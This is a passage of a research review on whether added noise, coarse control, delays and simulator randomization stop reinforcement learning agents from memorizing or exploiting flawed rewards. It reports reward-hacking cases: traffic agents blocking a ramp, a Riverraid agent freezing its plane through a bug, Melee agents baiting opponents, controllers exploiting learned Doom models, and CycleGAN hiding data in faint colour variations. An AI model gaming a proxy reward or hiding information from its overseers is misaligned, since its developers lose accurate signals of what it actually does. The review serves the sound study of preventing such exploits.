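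Gym, a software library that many researchers use to run Atari games, offers several versions of each game. Gym's *Atari* documentation recommends version 5, which follows Machado and colleagues' advice. The older versions have different defaults, and users can set the probability that an action is repeated. Gym can also vary how many frames each action lasts. Readers therefore cannot tell how much noise an agent faced just from knowing that it played a Gym version of a game.

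Not all Atari research uses sticky actions. *First return, then explore* treats tests randomized only by no-ops at the start as outdated and leaves them out of its main comparisons. It also notes that Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all the standard Atari games in 2020, but under mostly deterministic conditions.

At least some recent work still uses sticky actions. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), for example, used the standard 25 percent setting. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) argue in *STORI* that this kind of noise is too narrow. They created versions of four Atari games with other kinds of randomness and tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two systems that learn to predict how a game will unfold. In Breakout, random events outside the agent's control, such as the ball bouncing off a brick without breaking it, reduced performance to 15 percent of its usual level.

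Barsainyan and colleagues conclude that robustness to sticky actions does not guarantee robustness to other disturbances. However, their formula for sticky actions actually describes random actions, because it replaces the agent's choice with a random draw that does not depend on the previous action.

### Memorization that survives noise

Noise easily defeats the Brute because the Brute needs an exact history to repeat. A neural network can memorize more flexibly, which helps explain why noise did not reliably prevent or detect memorization in Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments.

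Their agents moved around small grid mazes and could earn at most 2.1 points in each. After training on ten of the simplest mazes, the best agents earned the full 2.1 on those mazes but about −0.1 on new ones. The researchers then randomly switched which objects were good and bad in each training maze, so that no general rule could tell the agents what to collect. After training on 1,000 such mazes, the best agents still averaged about 2.0 on them and −0.1 on new mazes.

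Noise during training hardly hindered memorization in the simplest mazes. In larger mazes with scattered obstacles, random starts and sticky actions together made it harder to memorize a large set of them. In the hardest mazes, which had winding corridors, the noise made no significant difference to training scores.

Raising the stickiness did not make noise a better test. Zhang and colleagues varied the stickiness across its whole range and tried two definitions of the rule. Agents trained on ten mazes still scored about as well on their training mazes as agents trained on 10,000 did on theirs, although they did much worse on new mazes.

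The paper compares what the agents had learned to a "soft" lookup table. An agent that moves one square too far because of a repeated action can see where it is and has often learned what to do from there. Random starts could sometimes expose memorization in an agent trained on only a few mazes by placing it far from its usual route. They were less useful for agents trained on many mazes with scrambled rewards, because those agents had also learned to navigate.

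This is a serious objection to using noise as a general test, but mistakes did unusually little harm in these mazes. An agent had 200 steps to finish and lost only 0.01 points for walking into a wall. In an Atari game, an agent can lose a life by jumping a few frames late. The experiment therefore shows that memorization can survive noise when the agent can recover from mistakes, but it provides less evidence about exploits that need exact timing.

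*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018), by a different group, suggests that the amount of variety matters. The researchers trained agents from different numbers of random starting conditions. In a task where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box, five starting conditions were enough for the agent to handle new box positions. When the researchers added four more boxes and told the agent which one to aim for, even 100 were not enough.

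They also scrambled the rewards in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. An agent with one starting condition learned the scrambled rewards, but an agent with 100 could not memorize them all and learned the real task instead, as long as some of the original reward remained. So varied starts can prevent memorization if there are enough for the task's complexity. The 31 starts that Atari's no-ops allow may be too few for a complicated game.

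Zhang and colleagues recommend testing agents on unseen levels, even when the environment is already noisy. Atari games have few levels to set aside, but many have alternative modes and difficulty settings, which Machado and colleagues added to the Arcade Learning Environment. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a proposal by Farebrother and colleagues to use these modes as tests. That paper runs its own experiments on CoinRun, a game with separate levels for training and testing.

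Testing an agent on new levels is a better check for memorized routes than for exploits. A route memorized in one maze won't work in another, but a bug in the code that controls enemies or scoring may be present on every level, so an agent that has learned to use it could do as well on the test levels as in training.

### High scores that noise leaves alone

All of these experiments judge agents by a proxy reward, either the game's score or something similar, so they cannot show whether an agent plays as the designers intended. DQN scored 673 in Space Invaders without sticky actions and 687 with them, which suggests that it did not depend on exact repetition. But an exploit that still works with sticky actions would produce similar scores.

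Whether an agent reacts to the screen is separate from whether it plays as intended. Sticky actions would ruin the Brute's score even if it had memorized an ordinary way to win. A reactive agent might watch the screen closely to keep a reward loop going. Machado and colleagues warn that agents in some games can maximize their score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignoring what human players would consider the main goal.

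To find out whether sticky actions reduce exploits, researchers would have to count exploits separately from the score. They could train one group of agents with sticky actions and another without, then check how often each group used a known bug or abandoned the intended goal. None of the benchmark comparisons above includes such a count.

Action noise barely disrupts some unwanted strategies. Hausknecht and Stone note that random repeats have no effect on a policy that always chooses the same action. In the timing model, such a policy never needs to change action, so its success rate stays at 100 percent at any level of stickiness. The simplest example is doing nothing. Toromanoff and colleagues, who used sticky actions in all their experiments, report that agents in Tennis can learn never to serve, because random play early in training loses far more points than it wins.

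## Noisy observations and coarser control

Sticky actions change a move after the agent has chosen it. Engineers can also limit what the agent sees, or how finely, how soon and how often it can act. All of these limits make an agent less precise, but they hinder different exploits.

*Observation noise* is random error or missing detail in what the agent perceives. *Rounding* restricts an action to certain values, such as steering angles in whole degrees. *Delay* is the time before a chosen action takes effect, and a *rate limit* caps the number of actions in a given period. Only observation noise requires randomness. Under the other three limits, the same moves can still produce the same result every time, so a program like the Brute could learn a sequence of moves that fits within them and replay it.

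| Limit | Exploits it should hinder | Exploits it should leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | Those that depend on an exact position or a faint signal | Fixed lists of moves, which ignore observations |
| Rounding | Those that need a value between the permitted ones | Those that use a permitted value, such as standing still |
| Delay | Those that need a quick reaction to a surprise | Those the agent can plan in advance |
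| Rate limit | Those that need many actions in quick succession | Slow or passive ones |

An agent can often reduce observation noise by averaging. If the errors in successive frames are independent, averaging n frames divides the typical error by √n. An agent that locates an object with a typical error of 4 pixels could reduce it to about 1 pixel by averaging 16 frames, which takes roughly a quarter of a second at 60 frames per second. The object would have to stay still or move predictably during that time.

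Rounding an agent's actions can rule out an exploit. An agent that steers in whole degrees cannot use a glitch that needs 31.3 degrees. But a glitch that works at exactly 31 degrees becomes easier to trigger, because any choice between 30.5 and 31.5 rounds to 31.

In *CALE*, Farebrother and Castro describe a version of Atari control in which coarseness can remove entire moves. The agent puts a simulated joystick anywhere inside a circle of radius 1, and a direction registers only if the stick passes a threshold. A diagonal has to pass the threshold on both axes at once, which is impossible if the threshold is above about 0.71. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore prevent any exploit that needs a diagonal, along with any intended play that needs one.

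In a game that repeats exactly, an agent can overcome a fixed delay by sending every move early. The delay matters when the agent has to react to something it can't foresee. In a fighting game, for example, an agent has time to block an attack that takes 15 frames to land if the delay is 12 frames, but not if it is 18. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark, uses this kind of calculation to determine whether an agent can always, sometimes or never react to a given attack.

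### Finer control and better information

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more reward hacking. They built nine flawed proxy rewards in four environments and varied control precision and observation quality.

In a traffic simulation, the agent controlled the acceleration of some cars while the others drove like people. In a COVID simulation based on data from Austin, Texas, it tightened or loosened social distancing rules. In the third environment, it gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth was Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

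Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward. In their main experiment, they varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly for four of them.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Change in true reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
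| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Abrupt fall |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No fall |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
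| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Gradual fall |

The abrupt falls came with a change in behavior. When the traffic proxy rewarded average speed, small networks let their cars merge onto a highway from a ramp, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

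To test control precision, Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration in the traffic simulation to the nearest multiple of a step size, ε. With ε at 0.5, for example, an acceleration of 1.3 becomes 1.5. As they made ε smaller, the proxy reward stayed roughly the same and the true reward fell.

The agents earned about the same proxy reward with coarse control as with fine control, so the usual argument for noise, that it reduces the reward from exploits, does not quite explain this result. Coarse control seems to have led training to policies that served the true goal better, though a developer who could see only the proxy reward would not have noticed the improvement.

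Pan and colleagues describe the blocked ramp only when they compare network sizes, so it is unclear how rounding changed the driving. Rounding could not have ruled out that exploit directly, because a car that stays put needs zero acceleration, and zero is a multiple of every step size.

The test of observations used the COVID simulation, where the agent sees test results and not the true number of infections. With a higher rate of random testing, the agent earned a similar proxy reward and a slightly lower true reward.

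More testing could let an agent impose restrictions earlier. If 1 percent of people are infected, 100 random tests will find no cases about 37 percent of the time, while 1,000 tests will almost always find at least one. Larger networks did act earlier, and they kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They lost true reward because it included a political penalty for imposing rules before the public could see signs of an outbreak. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would have little reason to object to the extra testing.

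Both experiments cover very few cases. Pan and colleagues tried rounding only in traffic, with networks of a single size, and varied the testing only in the COVID simulation. They tried neither limit in Riverraid or on the simulated diabetes patient. They used these limits to measure the effects of capability, so they did not look for the setting that would best prevent reward hacking.

Riverraid shows how an exploit could avoid all four limits. Pan and colleagues used the game's score as the true reward, and one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skillfully and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, so they collected the reward for surviving without flying.

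Under the scheme used by Dharna and colleagues, the bug counts as a flaw in the environment, but it earned a high reward only because of the proxy. A frozen plane would probably earn few points under the game's own scoring. Pan and colleagues do not report how the agents triggered the bug, so coarser control might have made it harder to find. But if the plane then stayed frozen without further input, the agent needed no more observations or actions, and none of the limits would have reduced its reward.

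### A defense or a temporary weakness

The traffic result can be interpreted as showing that coarse control is a useful defense. The environment enforces the rounding, so an agent cannot learn to avoid it, just as a player cannot learn to move diagonally when the joystick threshold is too high. The defense also barely reduced proxy reward in the traffic test. If the intended task needs only coarse control, designers have little reason to allow finer control.

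The other interpretation is that coarse control makes the agent less capable. Pan and colleagues treat it this way, as they do small networks and short training. An agent that hasn't found an exploit with coarse control might find it with a larger network or more practice. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training eventually lowered the true reward, though larger networks had not.

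If coarse control is a lasting defense, the true reward should hold up as networks grow and the limit stays the same, but if it only weakens the agent, the true reward should eventually fall. To find out, researchers would have to vary network size and step size together, which the traffic test did not do.

Work on delay shows how an agent can overcome a limit that the environment still enforces. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) trained agents to play Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. They put each chosen action at the back of a queue, which delayed it by a fixed number of steps. The agent had to choose each action without knowing what the game would look like when that action took effect.

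To handle the delay, the researchers used a second neural network that predicted the game's next state from the current state and the next queued action. The agent applied this network once for each action in the queue to estimate the state in which its new move would take effect. With a delay of 12 frames, or a fifth of a second, an agent without prediction lost all six games against a top British player. An agent with prediction, trained for less than half as many days, won three of eight.

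These results measure skill, not exploits, but they suggest how long a delay would prevent an exploit. If the exploit depends on events the agent can predict, the delay works only until the agent learns to predict them. Better prediction helps the agent much less when the exploit depends on a surprise, such as an opponent's sudden attack. Similarly, a larger network can make better use of noisy observations, but it cannot recover information they don't contain.

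### Delays and rate limits in games

Most studies of delays and rate limits report only scores, but a few also describe how the agents played.

In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) used two kinds of learning algorithm to train Melee agents against the game's built-in opponent. Agents trained with one kind attacked and counterattacked much as people do. Agents trained with the other, a form of Q-learning, consistently tricked the opponent into killing itself. They moved to the edge of the stage and let it begin a two-hit attack. They lost a little reward from the first hit, but the second missed and sent the opponent to its death, which gained them much more.

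Both kinds of agent had the same fast reactions and reached similar average rewards, so fast control alone did not determine whether an agent adopted the exploit. The exploit may not need fast control, since much of it is standing in the right place. Firoiu and colleagues did not report whether the exploit still worked with a delay.

Human players also found a way to exploit one of the agents. One player crouched at the edge of the stage, and the agent did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. People take about a quarter of a second to react to what they see, so a delay of that length would not prevent an exploit like this.

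AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, gives some evidence on rate limits. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues allowed it at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, because the game was designed for human speed and removing that constraint would change the nature of the game. A stricter limit made the program weaker and, to their surprise, so did a looser one. They suggest that the faster agents may have devoted more of their training to precise control of individual fights and less to learning varied strategies.

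If that explanation is right, the rate limit changed what the agent learned as well as how fast it could play. But Vinyals and colleagues offer it only as a possibility, and they measured playing strength, not the mix of strategies. AlphaStar was rewarded mainly for winning, and sometimes for following strategies from human games, so fast fighting that won games was not reward hacking in the usual sense.

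Training on human play may also restrain agents. AlphaStar could select units and target some locations more precisely than people can, but it did not seem to use this advantage. Vinyals and colleagues credit its training on human games, which kept pushing it to play more like people do.

Real hardware also limits how quickly an agent can act. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a robot that watches an Atari game through a camera and moves a real joystick. The robot takes about 165 milliseconds, or roughly ten frames, to respond, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. The researchers trained policies for six hours on one robot, then moved them to another of the same design.

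The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, especially where timing mattered. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. Tiny physical differences were enough to spoil precise play of the intended kind, and they would probably also spoil an exploit that needed the same precision. When Javed and colleagues let the agent keep learning on the second robot, which they tried in two games, its performance improved. An exploit that failed after such a move might also come back with more training.

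### A signal too faint to see

Observation noise should work best against exploits that depend on tiny details. CycleGAN, which converts images from one style to another, provides a clear example, although it is not a reinforcement learning agent. One of its networks can turn aerial photographs into street maps, and another turns the maps back into photographs. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt photograph matches the original, which the designers hoped would make the maps faithful to the photographs.

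Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the rebuilt photographs contained details that the maps did not visibly show. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed only solid gray there. The first network had encoded the details in the map as color variations too faint for people to see, and the second had learned to decode them. This raised the training score without improving the map.

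The hidden signal was easily destroyed. When Chu and colleagues added random noise to the finished maps, a typical change of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the rebuilt photographs nearly as much as any larger change. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction.

Adding noise during training is a harder test, because the networks can adapt. They could stop using the hidden signal or make it more resistant to noise by repeating each detail across many pixels. Averaging 400 pixels would shrink random noise of 10 brightness levels to half a level, so the networks could still detect even a faint signal, though it would carry much less information.

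Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, tried this by adding noise to each translated image before the second network reconstructed the original. They then measured how sensitive the reconstruction was to further noise. Lower sensitivity could mean that the signal was gone or that it had become more robust, so they also replaced every color in the translated image with the nearest color that belongs in a real one, which removes faint variations, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. A large decline meant the network had relied on hidden data.

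On street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, training with noise reduced this gap by 67 percent and the sensitivity to noise by 79 percent. On aerial photographs and maps, it reduced the gap by 44 percent and the sensitivity by 12 percent. The translations also became slightly more accurate in both cases. Training with noise therefore seems to have removed part of the hidden signal rather than only strengthening it.

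There are two reasons for caution. In the Grand Theft Auto experiment, the researchers also gave less weight to rebuilding the original image, which reduces the incentive to hide data. They left that weight unchanged for the maps, where the effect was smaller. The color test could also miss data hidden by changing some pixels from one permitted color to another, because replacing each color with the nearest permitted one would leave those pixels unchanged.

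Rounding may work better than random noise. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022) compared the two in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*. One network labels each pixel of a street photograph as road, car, traffic sign and so on, and a second network rebuilds the photograph from the labels. The first network gives each pixel 20 scores, one for each class, and the researchers either rounded these scores or added noise to them before the second network received them. With 2-bit rounding, each score can take only four values.

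| Disturbance during training | Labeling accuracy (%) | Quality of rebuilt photograph (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 25.37 |
| Random noise, best result | 42.1 | 24.96 |
| Random noise, as strong as 2-bit rounding | 38.9 | 23.44 |
| 2-bit rounding | 45.1 | 25.30 |
| 1-bit rounding | 7.7 | 24.38 |

Accuracy here measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, so higher is better in both columns. As the random noise grew stronger, accuracy rose and fell with no clear pattern, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt conclude that rounding helped because it limits how much information can pass between the networks.

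They assume the hidden signal had gone because the labels improved. But the photographs rebuilt after 2-bit rounding were almost as good as those rebuilt with no disturbance, which suggests the signal was still there. Twenty scores of 2 bits each can still carry 40 bits per pixel, more than the 24 bits in an ordinary color pixel. The rounding removed faint variations but left plenty of room to store the photograph in coarser ones.

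With 1-bit rounding, labeling collapsed while the rebuilt photographs remained fairly good. The first network may have used its little remaining capacity to encode the photograph rather than to label it accurately. That would be a form of displacement, because the hidden data would have moved from faint details into the labels themselves. Such severe rounding may also have disrupted training in other ways. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt did not test which explanation is right.

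## Noise in simulators of robots and games

An agent trained in a simulator usually has to work outside it later. Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the world it models the *reality gap*. If a simulated wheel grips too well, or a simulated sensor never flickers, the agent may learn behavior that depends on the error, and then score well in training but fail on the real machine. Noise might prevent this by making the inaccurate parts of the simulator too unpredictable to rely on.

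Atari researchers test an agent in the same game that contains the glitch, so an exploit can keep earning points. Testing on a real robot can expose an exploit that depends on a simulator's errors, because those errors don't exist on the robot.

### Three levels of noise on a small robot

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey ran an early test of this idea on the Khepera, a round, two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimeters across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how its motors and sensors behaved and built a simulator from the measurements. They then used a genetic algorithm to produce neural networks that controlled the simulated robot, starting with 64 random networks and repeatedly replacing weak ones with mutated combinations of stronger ones.

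One task was to cover as much ground as possible without hitting anything, and the other was to drive to a lamp. For each task, the researchers ran the algorithm five times with no noise, five times with the noise they had measured on the real robot, and five times with twice that amount. They then loaded the controllers onto the real Khepera. They gave each controller two marks out of 10, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behavior matched. The table shows the average marks.

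| Task | Noise in the simulator | Quality in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best results on both tasks, but the researchers awarded the marks themselves, and each average covers only five controllers. Without one very bad controller, the average match in the last row would rise to about 6.3.

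In the noiseless simulator, one obstacle avoider always turned by exactly 90 degrees, which let it circle the arena forever and score well. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route. Its network was also blind on one side, and it hit things. Noise should remove brittle exploits of this kind.

One controller from the simulator with double noise performed very badly on the real robot. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were only just lit, and their signals were too weak to drive both wheels forward together. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally raised both signals at once, and the robot advanced. The real sensors were not noisy enough for this to happen, so the robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the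 rear wall. The researchers gave the controller 7 for its behavior in simulation but 2 for the match between its simulated and real behavior, the lowest mark in the study.

Too much noise is an error like any other, and a learner can exploit it. Jakobi and colleagues call their evidence that noise can hide a simulator's deficiencies "inconclusive". Many controllers coped with their simulator's failure to model differences between individual sensors, but the researchers point out that the Khepera robot is probably much easier to simulate than most.

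### Jakobi's theory of what to randomize

Two years later, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposed a method for deciding which parts of a simulator to randomize and when. The method starts from the observation that a simulator has to be accurate only in the parts that a controller uses.

The *base set* consists of the real interactions between robot and surroundings that the designer chooses to model because the task needs them, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The rest of the simulator consists of what Jakobi calls implementation aspects. These are details that the designer had to fill in somehow but that have no basis in reality. The method has three steps:

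1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and model it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, by enough that a controller that depends on any of them becomes unreliable.
3. Vary the base set slightly from trial to trial as well, so that controllers have to tolerate its inaccuracies, but not by so much that no good controller evolves.

The second step should leave only controllers that use nothing outside the base set, and the third should narrow these to the ones that can cope with errors inside it. Jakobi argues that a controller with both properties will work on the real robot, however crude the simulator is.

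The argument for the second step depends on averaging over several trials. Suppose one controller scores 100 when an arbitrary detail has one value and 0 when it has another, while a second controller ignores the detail and always scores 80. If the detail never changes, the first controller can win by 100 to 80. If the two values are equally likely in each trial, the first controller averages 50 and should lose, but it would still win half of all single-trial evaluations. To win over 10 trials, it would need the favorable value at least nine times, which happens in about 1 percent of evaluations.

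Jakobi wants these changes to happen between trials, because a controller can learn to rely on noise that is always present. The light seeker could rely on double noise in every trial. If the noise level had varied between trials, the same controller would have done badly in the quiet ones. Jakobi still includes realistic sensor and motor noise within each trial, but he varies its level between trials too.

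Jakobi tested the method on two robots. In the first experiment, a Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn toward that side at a T-junction. The simulator took about 300 lines of code and contained no T-junction. Partway through each trial, it moved the robot from one straight corridor to the middle of another, facing the wall. A real maze would have an opening behind the robot at that point, but the simulated corridor had a solid wall. He randomized the sensor readings from that stretch of wall so that controllers could not use them. He also varied the size of the corridors, the starting angle, and the response of the wheels and sensors.

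An evolved controller performed the task in all 60 trials on the real robot. A third of the trials took place in a corridor 11 centimeters wide, narrower than any in training.

The second experiment used a camera that moved around an arena on overhead rails and had to approach a white triangle rather than a white square. In earlier work, researchers had evolved controllers directly on this machine. Those controllers were about 80 percent reliable under suitable lighting but failed completely when flashing lights were hung above the arena.

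Jakobi set ranges for pixel brightness instead of simulating the lights. On a scale from 0 to 15, a pixel aimed at either shape always read between 14 and 15, and one aimed at a bare wall read between 0 and 13. Within those ranges, the readings flickered in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed constant in the rest. Pixels aimed at the floor or ceiling could take any value. With the real lights flashing, an evolved controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi's body was blocking the light.

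Both controllers worked when transferred from simulation to real robots. But Jakobi did not report evolving controllers in the same simulators without the random changes, so the results don't show how much the randomness helped.

### What the designer has to know

The method requires the designer to know in advance which interactions are sufficient for the task and roughly how inaccurate the model of them is. The designer also has to list the implementation aspects, which Jakobi considers the hardest part because many arise by accident and are hard to spot. An unnoticed error stays the same in every trial, so a controller can still exploit it.

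Randomization also makes learning harder. For the camera robot, Jakobi first tried the type of network that had worked in the earlier experiments. Repeated runs produced no reliable controller, and he had to switch to another type.

Designers can sometimes do without randomization. Jakobi (1998), in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, evolved controllers for an eight-legged robot in a simulator that was accurate only for successful walking. It did not model leg collisions or belly dragging, since a robot that walks properly does neither. Penalties for instability and dragging discouraged controllers from entering the unrealistic part of the simulator, and Jakobi found he needed no random variation. He reports that the controllers worked on the real robot, though it had no sensors to record its leg movements. He concedes that the approach may not help when designers cannot predict what successful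 behavior will involve.

The theory deals only with errors in the simulator, so even a perfect application of it would not prevent some exploits. An exploit that relies on a flawed reward and real physics belongs to the base set and will also work on the real robot.

Putting noise in the controller can reduce how much a designer needs to know in advance about a simulator's weak points. In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton evolved networks for a simulated four-legged robot that had to climb over a wall, adding small random errors to the weights each time a network was built. Stanton then tested the robots with friction that varied unpredictably, as a stand-in for the reality gap. Controllers evolved without the errors did worse than before, while those evolved with them showed no significant change. The designer did not have to identify friction as a weak point of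 the simulator. But the test was done in simulation with only one kind of disturbance, and it does not show that noisy weights would prevent a controller from exploiting a consistent error.

### Exploiting a learned model of Doom

Jakobi's designers wrote their own simulators and could check them for arbitrary details. A *world model*, by contrast, is a neural network that learns to imitate an environment from recordings, so nobody chooses its details. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside such a model and measured how the amount of randomness affected its performance in the original game.

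The game was a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooter *Doom*. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent must dodge them. It scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute of play. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller on these predictions instead of the real game.

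In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all during some runs. It could also make a fireball disappear as it began to form by moving in certain ways. Neither is possible in the real game. The controller could also read the internal state of the predicting network, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

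The predicting network assigns probabilities to a range of possible next frames, and the program picks one at random. A setting called *temperature* (τ) controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the program nearly always picks the likeliest outcome. At a temperature of 1, it follows the learned probabilities, and above 1 it picks unlikely outcomes more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The table shows average scores, with the spread (standard deviation) after the ±.

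| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were almost perfect in the model and slightly worse than random play in the real game. As the temperature rose, scores in the model fell steadily, while scores in the real game rose and then fell. Choosing the temperature by scores in the model alone would have led to the worst setting, so finding the right amount of noise required tests in the real game.

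The low-temperature results are weaker evidence about exploits than they look. At a temperature of 0.10, the program almost never picked the less likely outcome in which a fireball forms, so the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, and the agent did not need a trick to survive. Raising the temperature to 1 brought the fireballs back, which probably explains much of the improvement.

Raising the temperature from 1.00 to 1.15 is a better test of noise beyond what the model had learned. The score in the model fell by 227 points, while the score in the real game rose by 224. That rise is about three times the uncertainty from testing on 100 games, so luck in the test games probably doesn't explain it. But the paper gives only one result for each temperature, and training again might have given a different one. It also doesn't report how often the controllers suppressed fireballs at each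 setting.

Raising the noise setting to 1.30 lowered the average score by about 30 percent but made the controller much more consistent. Ha and Schmidhuber describe its strategy as less risky.

### Many versions of the same model

In a footnote to *Dropout's Dream Land*, Wellmer and Kwok (2021) report that they could not reproduce the temperature results. They give no details, but this is a reason to be careful with the exact figures. They tried another way of making a learned model unpredictable, with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network. Programmers normally turn dropout off once a network has finished learning, but Wellmer and Kwok left it on in the learned model while the controller trained, so the controller faced a slightly different version of the model at every step.

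They tested this on the same Doom scenario and on CarRacing, a driving game seen from above. The table gives average scores in the original games, with slightly simplified scoring for CarRacing.

| How the controller trained | Doom | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | 849 | 399 |
| Fixed model with a little random noise added to its predictions | – | 455 |
| New dropout pattern each episode | 786 | 601 |
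| New dropout pattern each step | 933 | 625 |
| New pattern each step, in a model that had not learned with dropout | 339 | −43 |
| Random play | 210 | −50 |

Dropout at each step improved the Doom score by 10 percent and the CarRacing score by 57 percent. The dropout model's prediction error on new data, measured with dropout turned off, was the same as the ordinary model's in Doom and larger in CarRacing, so the model had not become more accurate. Wellmer and Kwok conclude that the benefit came from forcing the controller to succeed in many versions of the game, which made errors in any one version harder to exploit. They infer this from the scores and did not look for particular exploits.

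The fifth row shows how randomness can change the task. A model trained without dropout made meaningless predictions when parts of it were randomly disabled, and the controller learned little of use. When the model had been trained with dropout, scores in the real games improved as the dropout rate rose to somewhere between 10 and 20 percent, and then declined.

These results partly conflict with Jakobi's advice to vary the simulator between trials. Changing the dropout pattern at every step worked better than changing it once per episode, which in Doom did worse than no dropout. Wellmer and Kwok attribute the advantage of changing it at every step to the controller seeing over a thousand times as many versions of the model. Jakobi worried that controllers would come to rely on noise that is always present, but these controllers did well in the original games, where the noise was absent,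 so they can't have relied on it much.

### Why some errors always remain

*Domain randomization*, which varies the physics or appearance of a simulator during training, applies a similar idea to modern robots. But no amount of variation makes an imperfect simulator entirely safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts the definition of hackable rewards from Skalse and colleagues to simulators. Let J(π) be a policy's average return in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its average return in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

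J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The first policy is better in reality, and the second is better in the simulator. The paper proves that, as with rewards, such a pair always exists unless the two rankings are identical or one of them ranks all policies equally. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states and actions, and it holds even if the agent considers only policies that are nearly the best available. The theorem also applies to a world model with a raised temperature, because that is another imperfect simulator.

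The two policies may differ by a negligible amount, however, so the paper also asks how large the disagreement can be. Let δ be the simulator's largest error in predicting the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1. Reality and the simulator cannot prefer opposite policies by more than ε each if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

The left side is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards matter to the agent. If δ is 0.001 and the agent looks 10 steps ahead, the disagreement is at most about 0.1 points out of a possible 10. If it looks 100 steps ahead, the limit rises to 10 points out of 100. The guarantee is therefore stronger when the agent looks fewer steps ahead or the simulator is more accurate. Extra noise could weaken the guarantee by increasing δ, even when it makes a particular exploit harder to use.

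Much recent work on learned simulators tries to repair or avoid their errors. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that a policy reaches after it changes, because they differ from the simulator's training data. To address this, World-VLA-Loop, a system in that survey, adds the updated policy's experience to the training data. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalizes sequences of actions for which the model's predictions seem badly wrong, and *RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to repair errors that policies exploit.

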